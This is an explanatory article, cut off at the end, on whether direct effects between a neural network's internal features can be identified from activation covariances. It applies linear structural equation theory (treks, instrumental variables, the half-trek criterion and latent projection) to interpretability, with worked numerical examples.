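# Can direct effects between a neural network's internal features be identified from activation covariances?

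## Direct effects, covariances and hidden common causes

In statistics, a causal effect is identifiable when the distribution of the measured variables leaves only one possible value for it. The question matters most where experiments are impossible. An epidemiologist can record how much people smoke but cannot order them to smoke. For linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term, statisticians know a good deal about which effects follow from the covariances alone, even when some common causes went unrecorded. (The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means.)

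An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Although an experimenter can see every activation, read every weight, and rerun the computation with any activation altered, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks work internally, rely heavily on activation statistics and usually study a small part of a network at a time. Anything they leave out may be a hidden common cause of the features they keep. Applying this theory to neural networks therefore means asking whether the covariances of a few internal features determine the direct effects between them.

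### Features and direct effects

A feature is a single number computed from a network's activations, with one value per input. It can be the output of one neuron or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sparse combination of many learned directions, each with its own latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, as much of the field does, and gives the usual reason for preferring latents to neurons, which is that latents are often easier to interpret.

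*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the direct effect of one variable on another as the sensitivity of the second to changes in the first while all other variables in the analysis are held fixed. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug's direct effect on the disease is its effect when aspirin intake is held fixed. In a linear system, this is the drug's coefficient in the equation for the disease, whatever the level of aspirin. In a nonlinear system, the direct effect depends on that level, and there may be as many direct effects as there are levels.

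"Everything else in the analysis" is doing a lot of work in that definition. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) prefers to speak of a direct effect only in relation to a particular choice of mediators, since the effect may still run through variables outside that choice. For linear models, Sturma and Drton (2025), in *Trek-Based Parameter Identification for Linear Causal Models With Arbitrarily Structured Latent Variables*, give the exact bookkeeping. Let Λ be the matrix of coefficients among all variables, and split the variables into the observed ones, O, and the latent ones, L. The effects that look direct to someone who sees only O are

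Λ̄ = Λ_OO + Λ_OL (I − Λ_LL)⁻¹ Λ_LO.

The first term contains the direct effects between observed variables. The second sums the effects along every directed path that passes only through latent variables. Sturma and Drton call the total a semi-direct effect. In their example, traffic density affects carbon monoxide through air pollution. If air pollution is unmeasured, the semi-direct effect of traffic density on carbon monoxide is the product of the two coefficients along that path.

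The same thing happens with neural networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes language models using transcoders, sparse models that replace a network's multilayer-perceptron blocks and whose units serve as features. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of every later block. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer version produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The language model and prompt were the same, but an effect that is indirect in one description is direct in the other. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter graph easier to read but warn that its causal structure differs from that of the underlying model. Any claim that one feature directly affects another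 therefore needs to specify which features the description includes.

### Reasons to use covariances

Why bother with covariances when one can read the weights and change any activation at will?

A network's weights are limited evidence of which direct effects between features matter. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. The direct weight between two features, their "virtual weight", is the inner product of the direction that the earlier feature writes and the direction that the later one reads. Because there are far more features than dimensions, these directions overlap, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight whether or not the pair ever matters. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures the extent of this problem in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual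 stream. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's outputs is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Deleting the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats.

Ameisen and colleagues use activation statistics to make virtual weights easier to interpret. They multiply the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by E[a_i a_j]/E[a_j], where a_i and a_j are the two activations and E is the average over data. This sets the weight to zero for pairs that never fire together. They acknowledge that the correction depends so heavily on coactivation that some very small virtual weights rank near the top. The method also still takes the coefficient from the network's weights and uses the statistics only to adjust it. Estimating the coefficient from covariances alone is much harder.

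Interventions have a different weakness. An intervention sets or shifts an activation during a forward pass and records what changes downstream, but this can put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Patching that combines the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can produce a point at distance r√2 from the centre, well outside the disc. They also tested three popular intervention techniques on real models, and each moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than the natural baseline. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate pathways that stay dormant on ordinary inputs.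 These results do not show that intervention results are generally wrong, and Grant and colleagues do not claim that they are. Covariances avoid the problem because they are computed from activations on ordinary inputs.

Covariances also take little compute to estimate. One pass over a sample of inputs gives the covariance of every pair of features, whereas interventions need at least one extra run for each feature altered, and more if the intermediate features must be held fixed. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained has 30 million features, so a full covariance matrix would have about 450 trillion distinct entries. But on average only 235 of those features are active on a token, so each token contributes to about 27,500 pairwise products, which is manageable if we set aside I/O and storage. The advantage over gradients is smaller, since a single backward pass approximates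 the effects on one output of many small interventions.

Much of the field already works from covariances. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the common workflow, in which researchers rank latents by how their activations covary with some behaviour across natural prompts, then steer or ablate the highest-ranked ones. The scores may be correlations, differences in class means or probe coefficients, but for one latent and one binary target these are rescalings of one another. Guo and colleagues find that a high score is a poor guide to a large intervention effect. They also prove that natural activations carry no information about how an output responds along directions in which those activations never vary. The scores don't show which causes produced the covariance. A structural equation model gives an account of those causes,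 but it requires assumptions.

### The linear model and its graph

Take three features, A, B and C, each measured as a deviation from its mean:

A = ε_A
B = 0.5 A + ε_B
C = 2 B + ε_C

The direct effect of A on B is 0.5 and that of B on C is 2. A has no direct effect on C. The error terms ε contain all other influences on the features. For example, ε_B is the part of B's variation across inputs that A does not account for. In a network, the error terms are not noise in the ordinary sense, because the same input always produces the same activations.

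Now suppose B and C have a hidden common cause U, such as an unmeasured earlier feature. U has variance 1 and enters B with weight 0.75 and C with weight 0.8. If nothing else links the errors ε_B and ε_C, their covariance is 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The part of each error that doesn't come from U has just enough variance to bring that error's total variance to 1. A also has variance 1.

Drton (2016), in *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling*, does the same for the general case. He absorbs U into the error terms of the variables it affects, which makes those terms correlated. The direct effects stay the same, provided that U is only a common cause and does not lie on a path from one measured variable to another. Leaving out a mediator can change them. If B were unmeasured, A would have a semi-direct effect of 0.5 × 2 = 1 on C.

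For any number of variables the equations take the form

X = ΛᵀX + ε,

where the entry λ_vw of Λ is the direct effect of variable v on variable w, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors. Moving ΛᵀX to the left gives (I − Λ)ᵀX = ε, hence X = (I − Λ)⁻ᵀε, and so the covariance matrix of the measured variables is

Σ = (I − Λ)⁻ᵀ Ω (I − Λ)⁻¹.

The superscript −T means the inverse of the transpose. Everything on the right is unknown, everything on the left can come from data, and identification is the business of running the formula backwards. For the three features it gives these covariances:

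| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| C | 1 | 3.1 | 8.4 |

Without restrictions, the backward problem cannot be solved, because Λ and Ω together have far more entries than Σ. The restrictions come from a mixed graph. A directed edge v → w permits a nonzero coefficient λ_vw, a bidirected edge v ↔ w permits a nonzero error covariance ω_vw, and a missing edge fixes the corresponding number at zero. Latent projection turns a graph with hidden variables into a mixed graph, with a bidirected edge for each pair that a hidden variable confounds. The example's mixed graph is A → B → C together with B ↔ C. It has no arrow from A to C and no bidirected edge at A, so λ_AC, ω_AB and ω_AC are all zero.

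*Half-Trek Criterion for Generic Identifiability of Linear Structural Equation Models* (Foygel, Draisma and Drton, 2012) traces such drawings, known as mixed graphs or path diagrams, to the geneticist Sewall Wright's papers of 1921 and 1934. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) recounts an early application from 1920, in which Wright estimated how far heredity and environment determined the coat colours of guinea pigs. He drew the causal paths that Mendel's laws implied, wrote each observed correlation as a sum over the paths connecting two animals, and solved for the unknown strengths. In a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2 per cent, irregularities of development for 57.5 per cent, and the environment for very little. Wright could not have obtained these figures from the correlations without first assuming a diagram, and the method still requires one today.

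### The trek rule

In its modern form, Wright's sum over paths is a sum over treks. A trek between two variables is a path on which no two arrowheads meet. It may go against the arrows to a top variable and then along them, or it may cross one bidirected edge between these two parts. Each trek contributes the product of the coefficients on its directed edges and either the error variance of its top variable or, if it has a bidirected edge, the error covariance on that edge. The covariance of two variables is the sum of these products over all treks between them. This follows from expanding (I − Λ)⁻¹ as I + Λ + Λ² + …, whose entries add up the products of coefficients along directed paths. The covariance formula joins two such paths through an entry of Ω. In a graph without directed cycles, the series has finitely many nonzero terms.

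Three treks connect B and C. The edge B → C contributes 1 × 2 = 2, the edge B ↔ C contributes 0.6, and the trek B ← A → B → C contributes 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so their covariance is 3.1. The only trek between A and C is A → B → C, so their covariance is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The path A → B ↔ C is not a trek because two arrowheads meet at B. The hidden cause therefore contributes to the covariance of B and C but not to that of A and C.

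### Regression against the instrument

A researcher who ignores the hidden cause would regress C on B, and would get

σ_BC / σ_BB = 3.1 / 1.25 = 2.48.

The true effect is 2. Drton's general expression for the excess is the error covariance divided by the variance of the regressor, here 0.6/1.25 = 0.48. More data will not shrink the excess, because these covariances are already free of sampling error.

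Adding A to the regression as a control makes the estimate worse. The coefficient on B rises to 2.6, and A gets a coefficient of −0.3 although it has no direct effect on C. Controlling for A removes the part of B's variation that came from A, which was unconfounded, and leaves the confounded part. Adding more features to a regression can therefore increase the bias from confounding.

A does help, in another way. Since A reaches C only through B, its covariance with C is its covariance with B times the effect of B on C. Dividing,

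σ_AC / σ_AB = 1 / 0.5 = 2,

which is the right answer. In this role A is an instrument: a variable that affects the target only through the cause of interest and shares no hidden cause with the target. Foygel and colleagues illustrate the idea with smoking in pregnancy. Income or genes may influence both a mother's smoking and her baby's birth weight, but the local cigarette tax presumably influences birth weight only through smoking, so the tax can serve as the instrument.

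The data cannot confirm that A has no direct effect on C. If A had a direct effect of 0.3, the ratio would be 1.3/0.5 = 2.6, as far off as the worst regression above, and the covariances would not reveal the error. The instrument graph fits any covariance matrix of three variables with σ_AB ≠ 0 perfectly, because it has six free parameters (two coefficients, one error covariance, three error variances) for six distinct covariances. Leaving out the arrow from A to C therefore has to be justified by outside knowledge, which comes from economics if A is a tax and from what is known about the network if A is a feature.

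### Generic and rational identifiability

The ratio also fails if A has no effect on B, because σ_AB and σ_AC are then both zero and the ratio is 0/0. No other formula can recover the effect of B on C from the covariances in this case. If the arrow from A to B is removed and all else stays the same, the remaining covariances are σ_BB = 1, σ_BC = 2.6 and σ_CC = 7.4. These are consistent with any real number ℓ as the effect of B on C, provided the error covariance is 2.6 − ℓ and the error variance of C is 0.64 + (2.6 − ℓ)². For example, the effect could be −10, zero or 2.6. If it is zero, the whole association is due to hidden causes, and if it is 2.6, there is no hidden cause.

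The instrument graph therefore determines the effect for some parameter values but not others, so a useful definition of identifiability has to allow a few exceptions. Foygel and colleagues call a graph generically identifiable if the map from (Λ, Ω) to Σ is one-to-one outside a proper algebraic subset of the parameter space, meaning the solutions of some polynomial equations that do not hold everywhere. Such a subset has lower dimension than the parameter space, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would land in it with probability zero. For the instrument graph, the exceptional set consists of the parameters with λ_AB = 0.

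Rational identifiability also requires a formula. *Efficient Symbolic Computations for Identifying Causal Effects* (Hollering, Misra and Sturma, 2026) defines a coefficient as rationally identifiable if it equals b/a, where a and b are polynomials in the covariances and a does not vanish identically on the model. The effect of B on C meets this definition with b = σ_AC and a = σ_AB. Once all the coefficients are known, the error covariances follow from Ω = (I − Λ)ᵀ Σ (I − Λ), so a formula for Λ also gives one for Ω. Every rationally identifiable graph is generically identifiable. Whether the converse can fail over the real numbers is less clear; Drton knew of no example in 2016. For some other graphs, a typical covariance matrix is compatible with a small number of solutions, such as three, and the covariances give no reason to prefer one of them.

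Both definitions concern exact covariances and almost every choice of parameters, which limits what they guarantee in practice. If the effect of A on B is 0.01 instead of zero, the ratio still works in principle. But with 10,000 independent Gaussian samples, the standard error of σ_AB is also about 0.01, so the denominator is indistinguishable from zero and the estimate could take almost any value. Network coefficients are also not drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Architecture or training may set a coefficient to exactly zero or tie several together, and a guarantee for almost every choice of parameters then covers the network only if its parameters lie outside the exceptional set.

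Symbolic algebra can always decide whether a graph is rationally identifiable, but in the worst case the computation required by the standard methods grows doubly exponentially with the graph's size. When Hollering and colleagues wrote, finding a complete characterisation that refers only to the graph was still an open problem. There are, however, several sufficient conditions that a computer can check quickly. They trace the first of these, the instrument, to Wright in 1928. The half-trek criterion of 2012 extended the idea to graphs in which no single variable qualifies as an instrument.

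## The half-trek criterion: theorems for hidden causes folded into error terms

When no single variable qualifies as an instrument, several variables may still determine the effects together, though some may be usable only after a correction. The half-trek criterion (HTC) tests for this using only the graph. It works on mixed graphs, so the hidden variables must first be removed, and latent projection is the standard method.

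### From hidden variables to bidirected edges

Latent projection keeps only the measured variables and redraws the edges by two rules. It draws v → w if the original graph has a directed path from v to w whose intermediate variables are all hidden. A direct arrow from v to w counts as such a path. It draws v ↔ w if some hidden variable has directed paths to both v and w that pass only through hidden variables.

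In a linear model, the coefficients on the new arrows are the semi-direct effects Λ̄ of the previous section. If the errors of the observed variables O are uncorrelated with those of the latent variables L, the new error covariance matrix is

Ω̄ = Ω_OO + Λ_LOᵀ (I − Λ_LL)⁻ᵀ Ω_LL (I − Λ_LL)⁻¹ Λ_LO.

For the earlier example with A, B, C and the hidden cause U, the formula again gives an error covariance of 0.6.

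Suppose A also influences U, the hidden common cause of B and C. Because U is hidden, the path A → U → C becomes an arrow from A to C in the projected graph, so A is no longer an instrument.

The projection discards some information that models retain when they keep the hidden causes as nodes. A single hidden cause of k features becomes k(k − 1)/2 bidirected edges, each with its own free covariance, although k weights determined them all. Van Ommen and Mooij (2018) also point out, in *Algebraic Equivalence of Linear Structural Equation Models*, that if each pair among three measured variables has its own hidden cause, the covariances must satisfy an inequality that the corresponding mixed graph does not impose.

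### The criterion

In a mixed graph, the parents of a node v, written pa(v), are the nodes with an arrow into v, and its siblings, sib(v), are the nodes that share a bidirected edge with v. A half-trek from y to p is either a directed path from y to p or a bidirected edge at y followed by a directed path to p. A single node also counts as a half-trek from itself to itself. The half-trek reachable set of v, htr(v), contains every node that a half-trek from v reaches, except v and its siblings. Each node in this set is a descendant of v or of one of v's siblings.

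The left side of a half-trek is its starting node. The right side contains every node on the half-trek, except the starting node if the first edge is bidirected. A system of half-treks from a set Y to a set P connects each node of Y to a different node of P. It has no sided intersection if no node is on the left side of two half-treks or on the right side of two. In an example from Foygel and colleagues, the pair 3 → 4 → 5 and 4 ↔ 1 has no sided intersection, because node 4, the only node in both, is on the right of the first and the left of the second. The pair 1 ↔ 4 and 3 → 4 → 5 does have a sided intersection, because node 4 is on the right of both.

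A set Y satisfies the half-trek criterion with respect to v if

1. Y has as many nodes as v has parents,
2. Y contains neither v nor any sibling of v, and
3. some system of half-treks from Y to pa(v) has no sided intersection.

Foygel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a graph is rationally identifiable if every node v has a set Y_v that satisfies the half-trek criterion, and the nodes can be ordered so that w comes before v whenever w is in both Y_v and htr(v). Mareis, Sturma and Drton (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Half-Trek Estimators in Linear Structural Equation Models*, call the members of Y_v witnesses.

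### Solving for the coefficients

The proof is an algorithm, and most of it is ordinary linear algebra. It starts from the covariance formula turned around,

Ω = (I − Λ)ᵀ Σ (I − Λ).

If the graph has no bidirected edge between y and v, the entry ω_yv on the left is zero. The right-hand side involves only the covariances and the unknown coefficients, so each missing bidirected edge gives one equation in those coefficients. This equation can be written as Cov(ε_y, ε_v) = 0, where ε_y is X_y minus the contributions of y's parents and ε_v is defined likewise for v.

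As it stands, the equation multiplies unknown coefficients into y by unknown coefficients into v. But if the coefficients into y are already known, ε_y is something one can compute, and the equation becomes linear in the coefficients into v:

Σ_p Cov(ε_y, X_p) λ_pv = Cov(ε_y, X_v),

with the sum over the parents p of v. One witness gives one such equation, and v has as many witnesses as parents, so the equations form a square system

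M λ = b.

Each witness y has a variable Z_y, which Mareis and colleagues describe as an instrument. Z_y is the residual ε_y if y is half-trek reachable from v, and the raw variable X_y if not. The row of M for y contains the covariances of Z_y with the parents of v, and the corresponding entry of b is the covariance of Z_y with v.

The covariance of X_y with ε_v is a sum over half-treks from v to y. If there are none, X_y is uncorrelated with ε_v and can be used unchanged, even if nobody knows what causes y. If y is half-trek reachable from v, X_y contains part of ε_v or of an error correlated with it, and using X_y unchanged would give a wrong equation. Subtracting the contributions of y's parents leaves only y's own error, which is uncorrelated with ε_v because y and v are not siblings. The ordering condition exists only because this subtraction needs the coefficients into y, so the algorithm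 has to solve y first. The order need not follow the arrows, and a witness can be downstream of the effect it helps to identify.

In the instrument example, C has one parent, B, which is also its sibling. B cannot be a witness for C because that would require ω_BC = 0, which is false. A can be a witness because it is not half-trek reachable from C, and A → B is a half-trek to the parent. M is then the single number σ_AB, b is σ_AC, and the solution is σ_AC/σ_AB = 2. For the effect of A on B, the witness is A itself, and the solution is σ_AB/σ_AA = 0.5. The instrument formula is the one-parent case of the criterion with a raw witness.

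To see a residual at work, move the hidden cause so that it affects A and C instead of B and C. Keep the direct effects at 0.5 and 2, the error variances at 1, and the error covariance at 0.6. The covariances are now σ_AB = 0.5, σ_BB = 1.25, σ_AC = 1.6 and σ_BC = 2.8. Regressing C on B gives 2.8/1.25 = 2.24, which is too high because of the trek B ← A ↔ C. B is no longer a sibling of C, so it can be the witness, but C ↔ A → B makes it half-trek reachable and its residual has to take its place. With ε_B = B − 0.5 A, the formula is

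(σ_BC − 0.5 σ_AC) / (σ_BB − 0.5 σ_AB) = (2.8 − 0.8) / (1.25 − 0.25) = 2.

In this graph, the result equals the coefficient on B in a regression that controls for A. In the original graph, controlling for A made the estimate worse. A researcher cannot determine from the covariances of the three features which graph applies, and so cannot tell from them whether to control for A.

Foygel and colleagues define their models with normally distributed errors, but the derivation uses only covariances. Network features can therefore have any distribution with finite variances, provided that the linear equations and the zeros in Ω hold.

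### Simple acyclic graphs always pass

The rearranged example belongs to a large class of graphs for which the criterion never fails. A mixed graph is simple if no pair of nodes has more than one edge between them, so that no cause shares a hidden cause with its own direct effect. If the graph is also acyclic, choosing Y_v = pa(v) for every node satisfies the criterion. This gives the right number of witnesses. No parent of v is a sibling of v, because that would put two edges between them. Each parent is a one-node half-trek to itself, and these half-treks share no nodes. Listing every node after its parents satisfies the ordering condition, whatever the half-trek reachable sets are. The covariances therefore determine the direct effects in such a graph for almost all parameters, however many hidden causes there are elsewhere.

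The qualifier "almost all" is still needed because some simple acyclic graphs have exceptional parameters that cannot be recovered. Drton reports that, in an acyclic mixed graph, every choice of parameters can be recovered exactly when no subgraph on two or more nodes has both a connected bidirected part and a directed part with only one sink (a node with no outgoing arrows). The instrument graph fails this condition because it contains both B → C and B ↔ C. The rearranged graph satisfies it, which is consistent with its formula, since the denominator is the variance of ε_B and cannot be zero.

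### Several parents and the role of the half-treks

With more than one parent, M must be invertible, and the criterion's third condition guarantees this. Hollering and colleagues describe a trial that randomises each patient's assigned dose depending on a baseline covariate. Patients do not always take the assigned dose, and hidden causes affect both the dose taken and the outcome. The outcome's parents are the dose taken and the covariate. The assigned dose has an arrow to the dose taken and can serve as its witness, while the covariate can serve as its own. The two half-treks share no node, so the two equations determine both effects.

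Sharing a node can make the equations redundant. Suppose that v has parents p and q, both confounded with v, and that the candidate witnesses y and z are independent with variance 1. They reach p and q only through a node w. The effects of y and z on w are 1 and 2, and the effects of w on p and q are 3 and 1. Then, with a row for each witness and a column for each parent,

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
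| y | 3 | 1 |
| z | 6 | 2 |

The row for z is twice the row for y, so the two witnesses give two equations but only one piece of information about the two effects. Other parameter values would not help. In the graph, every half-trek from y or z to p or q has w on its right side, so any two of them have a sided intersection. If y also has a direct effect γ on p, the top-left entry becomes 3 + γ and the determinant is 2(3 + γ) − 6 = 2γ. The half-treks y → p and z → w → q now have no sided intersection, and the equations have a unique solution unless γ is zero.

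Foygel and colleagues prove the general case by expanding the determinant of M as a signed sum over systems of treks from the witnesses to the parents. Each system contributes a product of coefficients, error variances and error covariances. Among the systems of half-treks with no sided intersection, they take one with the smallest total length and show that no other system contributes the same product. Its term therefore cannot cancel, so the determinant is not identically zero and vanishes only on a lower-dimensional set of parameters. *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models* (2026) restates the lemma for any two node sets of equal size and any division of the witnesses into raw variables and residuals.

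A raw variable can covary with a parent through any trek. For instance, a feature that has no effect on B may still covary with B because both depend on an earlier measured feature. Foygel and colleagues prove that relaxing the condition to allow any trek for raw witnesses identifies exactly the same graphs, because whenever a full trek would work, some other set of witnesses works with half-treks alone.

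Even when M is invertible for almost all parameters, it can be nearly singular, which makes estimates imprecise. Mareis and colleagues derived the standard errors of the half-trek estimator, including the uncertainty from earlier steps when witnesses are residuals. With one raw witness y and one parent p, n times the variance of the estimate tends to E[X_y² ε_v²]/σ_yp² as the sample size n grows. In the instrument example, this limit is 1/0.25 = 4 if A and the error of C are independent, so 10,000 independent samples give a standard error of 0.02. If σ_AB were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.2. Activations at neighbouring tokens of the same text are not independent samples, so treating them as independent will probably understate the error.

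### A five-node example

Example 5 of Foygel and colleagues uses residuals at nearly every step. The graph is a chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 whose bidirected edges include 1 ↔ 4 and 1 ↔ 5. Node 1 has no parents and needs no witness. The witness sets for the others are Y₂ = {5}, Y₃ = {2}, Y₄ = {2} and Y₅ = {3}. Three of the four witnesses are half-trek reachable from their targets: 5 from 2 along the chain, 2 from 4 through 4 ↔ 1 → 2, and 3 from 5 through 5 ↔ 1 → 2 → 3. So node 3 has to come before 5, 5 before 2, and 2 before 4. Writing out the one-by-one systems in that order gives these formulas:

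| Effect | Instrument | Half-trek to the parent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | X₂ | 2 itself | λ₂₃ = σ₂₃ / σ₂₂ |
| 4 → 5 | ε₃ | 3 → 4 | λ₄₅ = (σ₃₅ − λ₂₃σ₂₅) / (σ₃₄ − λ₂₃σ₂₄) |
| 1 → 2 | ε₅ | 5 ↔ 1 | λ₁₂ = (σ₂₅ − λ₄₅σ₂₄) / (σ₁₅ − λ₄₅σ₁₄) |
| 3 → 4 | ε₂ | 2 → 3 | λ₃₄ = (σ₂₄ − λ₁₂σ₁₄) / (σ₂₃ − λ₁₂σ₁₃) |

The formula for the first effect in the chain depends on the last node. X₅ itself would not be a valid instrument for the effect of 1 on 2, because it inherits variation from X₂ along the chain. Removing the contribution of node 4 leaves ε₅, which covaries with X₁ only because 1 and 5 share a hidden cause. The denominator in the third row is the error covariance ω₁₅. Hidden common causes usually obstruct identification, but this formula requires one and fails if ω₁₅ = 0.

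The calculation in this example also relies on every zero assumed in the graph. Overlooking a hidden cause of nodes 2 and 3, for instance, would bias the estimate of λ₂₃ and, through the residuals, potentially every later coefficient.

### Checking the criterion by maximum flow

Trying every possible set of witnesses would take exponential time. Foygel and colleagues avoid this by turning the search into a maximum-flow problem, which involves finding the most that can pass from a source to a sink through a network of limited capacity.

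For a node v and a set of allowed witnesses, the flow network contains a left copy L(y) of each allowed witness y and a right copy R(w) of every node w in the graph. Its edges run

- from the source to each L(y), and from L(y) to R(y),
- from L(y) to R(w) for each bidirected edge y ↔ w,
- from R(w) to R(u) for each arrow w → u, and
- from R(p) to the sink for each parent p of v.

Every copy has capacity 1. A half-trek from y to p corresponds to a path that runs from the source through L(y) and then through right copies to the sink. The capacities prevent two half-treks from sharing a node on the same side. A suitable set of witnesses exists if and only if the maximum flow equals the number of parents of v. In the example with the shared node w, both paths would have to pass through R(w), so the maximum flow is 1, but it needs to be 2.

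The full algorithm first marks the nodes without parents as solved, then passes repeatedly through the remaining nodes. For each remaining node v, it allows as witnesses the solved nodes and the nodes outside htr(v), except v and its siblings, and it marks v as solved if the flow is large enough. It stops when every node is solved or a complete pass solves no new nodes. For a graph with m nodes and no pair of opposite arrows, the running time is at most of order m⁵.

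If the algorithm stops early, all effects into the nodes it has solved are still rationally identifiable. Foygel and colleagues show a five-node graph in which the covariances of a typical model leave two solutions for the full set of coefficients, but both give the same value for every effect into node 5. Anyone studying the effects into one feature therefore needs the criterion to hold only for that feature and for the nodes whose residuals it uses, directly or through other residuals.

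### When infinitely many solutions remain

A graph that fails the half-trek criterion may still be identifiable. Foygel and colleagues give a companion theorem for proving that a graph is unidentifiable. It relies on the fact that each missing bidirected edge supplies only one equation, so if y and v are witnesses for each other, the same equation is counted twice. If every way of choosing the sets Y_v either breaks the half-trek criterion at some node or contains such a mutual pair, then almost every choice of parameters shares its covariance matrix with infinitely many others. The proof shows that the equations have too few independent derivatives with respect to the coefficients to determine them all. A single, larger maximum-flow computation decides whether the theorem applies, also in polynomial time.

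One consequence can be checked by counting edges. A graph on m nodes with more than m(m − 1)/2 directed and bidirected edges in total always leaves infinitely many solutions, because the m(m + 1)/2 distinct covariances must determine m error variances and one parameter per edge. The instrument graph has three nodes and three edges, which is the limit, so adding an arrow from A to C makes it unidentifiable. Graphs within the limit can also be unidentifiable. Removing the arrow from A to B leaves the instrument graph with only two edges, but then no formula recovers the effect of B on C.

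For 100 features, the limit is 4,950 edges, one for each pair. If a hidden variable influences all 100, latent projection draws a bidirected edge between every pair, so adding a single directed edge exceeds the limit. Any set of direct effects then fits the covariances equally well, because Ω can be set to (I − Λ)ᵀ Σ (I − Λ). The mixed graph is therefore the wrong representation for features that all depend on something like the topic of the text, unless the researcher can measure that common cause and include it.

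When there are fewer edges than the limit, some equations may be left over after solving for the coefficients. van Ommen and Mooij use them to test the graph. Suppose someone proposes the chain A → B → C, with no hidden causes, for the original three features. The equations for two of the missing bidirected edges are enough to find the coefficients, which leaves the equation for the missing edge between A and C, σ_AC σ_BB = σ_AB σ_BC. The left side is 1 × 1.25 = 1.25 and the right side is 0.5 × 3.1 = 1.55, so the chain is inconsistent with the covariances. The instrument graph has no equation left over to test.

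The two theorems leave some graphs undecided, such as the directed cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. Each node can use its parent as a witness without forming a mutual pair, so the companion theorem does not apply. The other theorem does not apply either, because every node is half-trek reachable from every other, so the first node in the order would need a witness solved before it. As Drton shows, one coefficient solves a quadratic equation, and typical covariances leave two solutions. For example, setting all three effects to 0.5 and all error variances to 1 produces exactly the same covariances as setting the effects to 2 and the error variances to 4. Requiring the feedback to settle to an equilibrium excludes the second solution, but this is an additional assumption. Some other undecided graphs are identifiable, and others have infinitely many solutions. Exhaustive counts show that few acyclic graphs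 with up to five nodes are undecided.

### Other criteria for mixed graphs

Before 2012, the most general test was the G-criterion, which Brito and Pearl published in its final form in 2006. It applies only to acyclic graphs and solves for the error covariances Ω along with the coefficients, so a node needs additional witnesses for any siblings that come earlier in the causal order. The half-trek method doesn't need these witnesses because it removes Ω from the equations at the start. Foygel and colleagues prove that every acyclic graph that passes the G-criterion also passes the half-trek criterion. The five-node chain above passes the half-trek criterion but fails the G-criterion.

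A 2005 decomposition by Jin Tian extends the half-trek criterion further. It groups the nodes of an acyclic graph that are connected through bidirected edges, then adds the parents of each group's members. The covariance matrix of the whole graph determines the covariance matrix of each smaller graph, and the whole graph is rationally identifiable if and only if every smaller graph is. Foygel and colleagues give a five-node graph that fails the half-trek criterion because the ordering requirements conflict, although both of its parts pass. Splitting the graph first is therefore useful even when speed doesn't matter, but it doesn't help if bidirected edges connect all the nodes.

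Several later methods generalise instruments. Auxiliary-variable methods subtract from a variable the effects on it that are already known, even if others remain unknown. Determinantal methods replace the ratio of two covariances with a ratio of determinants of parts of the covariance matrix. *Efficient Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models with Instrumental Cutsets* (2019) introduced a polynomial-time algorithm; earlier methods of similar power had exponential or unknown running times. According to the comparison in *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024), its 2020 successor, the auxiliary cutset method, covers every case that simple and conditional instruments, the half-trek criterion, auxiliary variables or instrumental cutsets can identify. Unlike the half-trek criterion, it applies only to acyclic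 graphs.

All of these tests are sufficient but not necessary. Complete methods exist, but they have limitations. Dörfler and colleagues reduced the worst-case time for deciding generic identifiability from doubly exponential to exponential, but their algorithm does not return the formulas, and Hollering and colleagues regard it as theoretical. Dörfler and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a particular covariance matrix has a single solution is at least as hard as any problem in the class coNP, the hardest of which are not expected to have fast algorithms. This result does not settle how hard the generic question is.

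Hollering and colleagues search for the simplest identification formulas first. For acyclic graphs, their algorithm finds every formula up to a chosen polynomial degree, in time that grows only slightly faster than polynomially with the number of nodes. If no node has more than s parents, searching up to degree 2s + 1 is enough to identify everything the half-trek criterion does. The corresponding bound for auxiliary cutsets, a broader criterion, is s⁴ + 2s³ + s². With at most three parents per node, these bounds are 7 and 144, so auxiliary cutsets may need far more complicated formulas. It is not known how large the degree can get in general.

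In June 2026, Mareis and colleagues still referred readers who need a complete criterion to symbolic algebra, and no later work appears to offer an efficient graphical one. A researcher whose feature graph fails the half-trek criterion should therefore run the companion test for infinitely many solutions before giving up on identifying the graph's effects. If that test is also inconclusive and the graph is acyclic, the researcher should try Tian's decomposition and the cutset methods.

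## Theorems that keep the hidden causes in the graph

Error covariances that come from the same hidden cause are related to each other, and latent projection discards these relations. Barber, Drton and colleagues (2022) keep the hidden variables as nodes and use these relations in *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models*.

### Rank in place of zeros

Their models split each error term into a part that comes from hidden variables and a part that belongs to the feature alone:

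X = ΛᵀX + ε, with ε = ΓᵀL + e.

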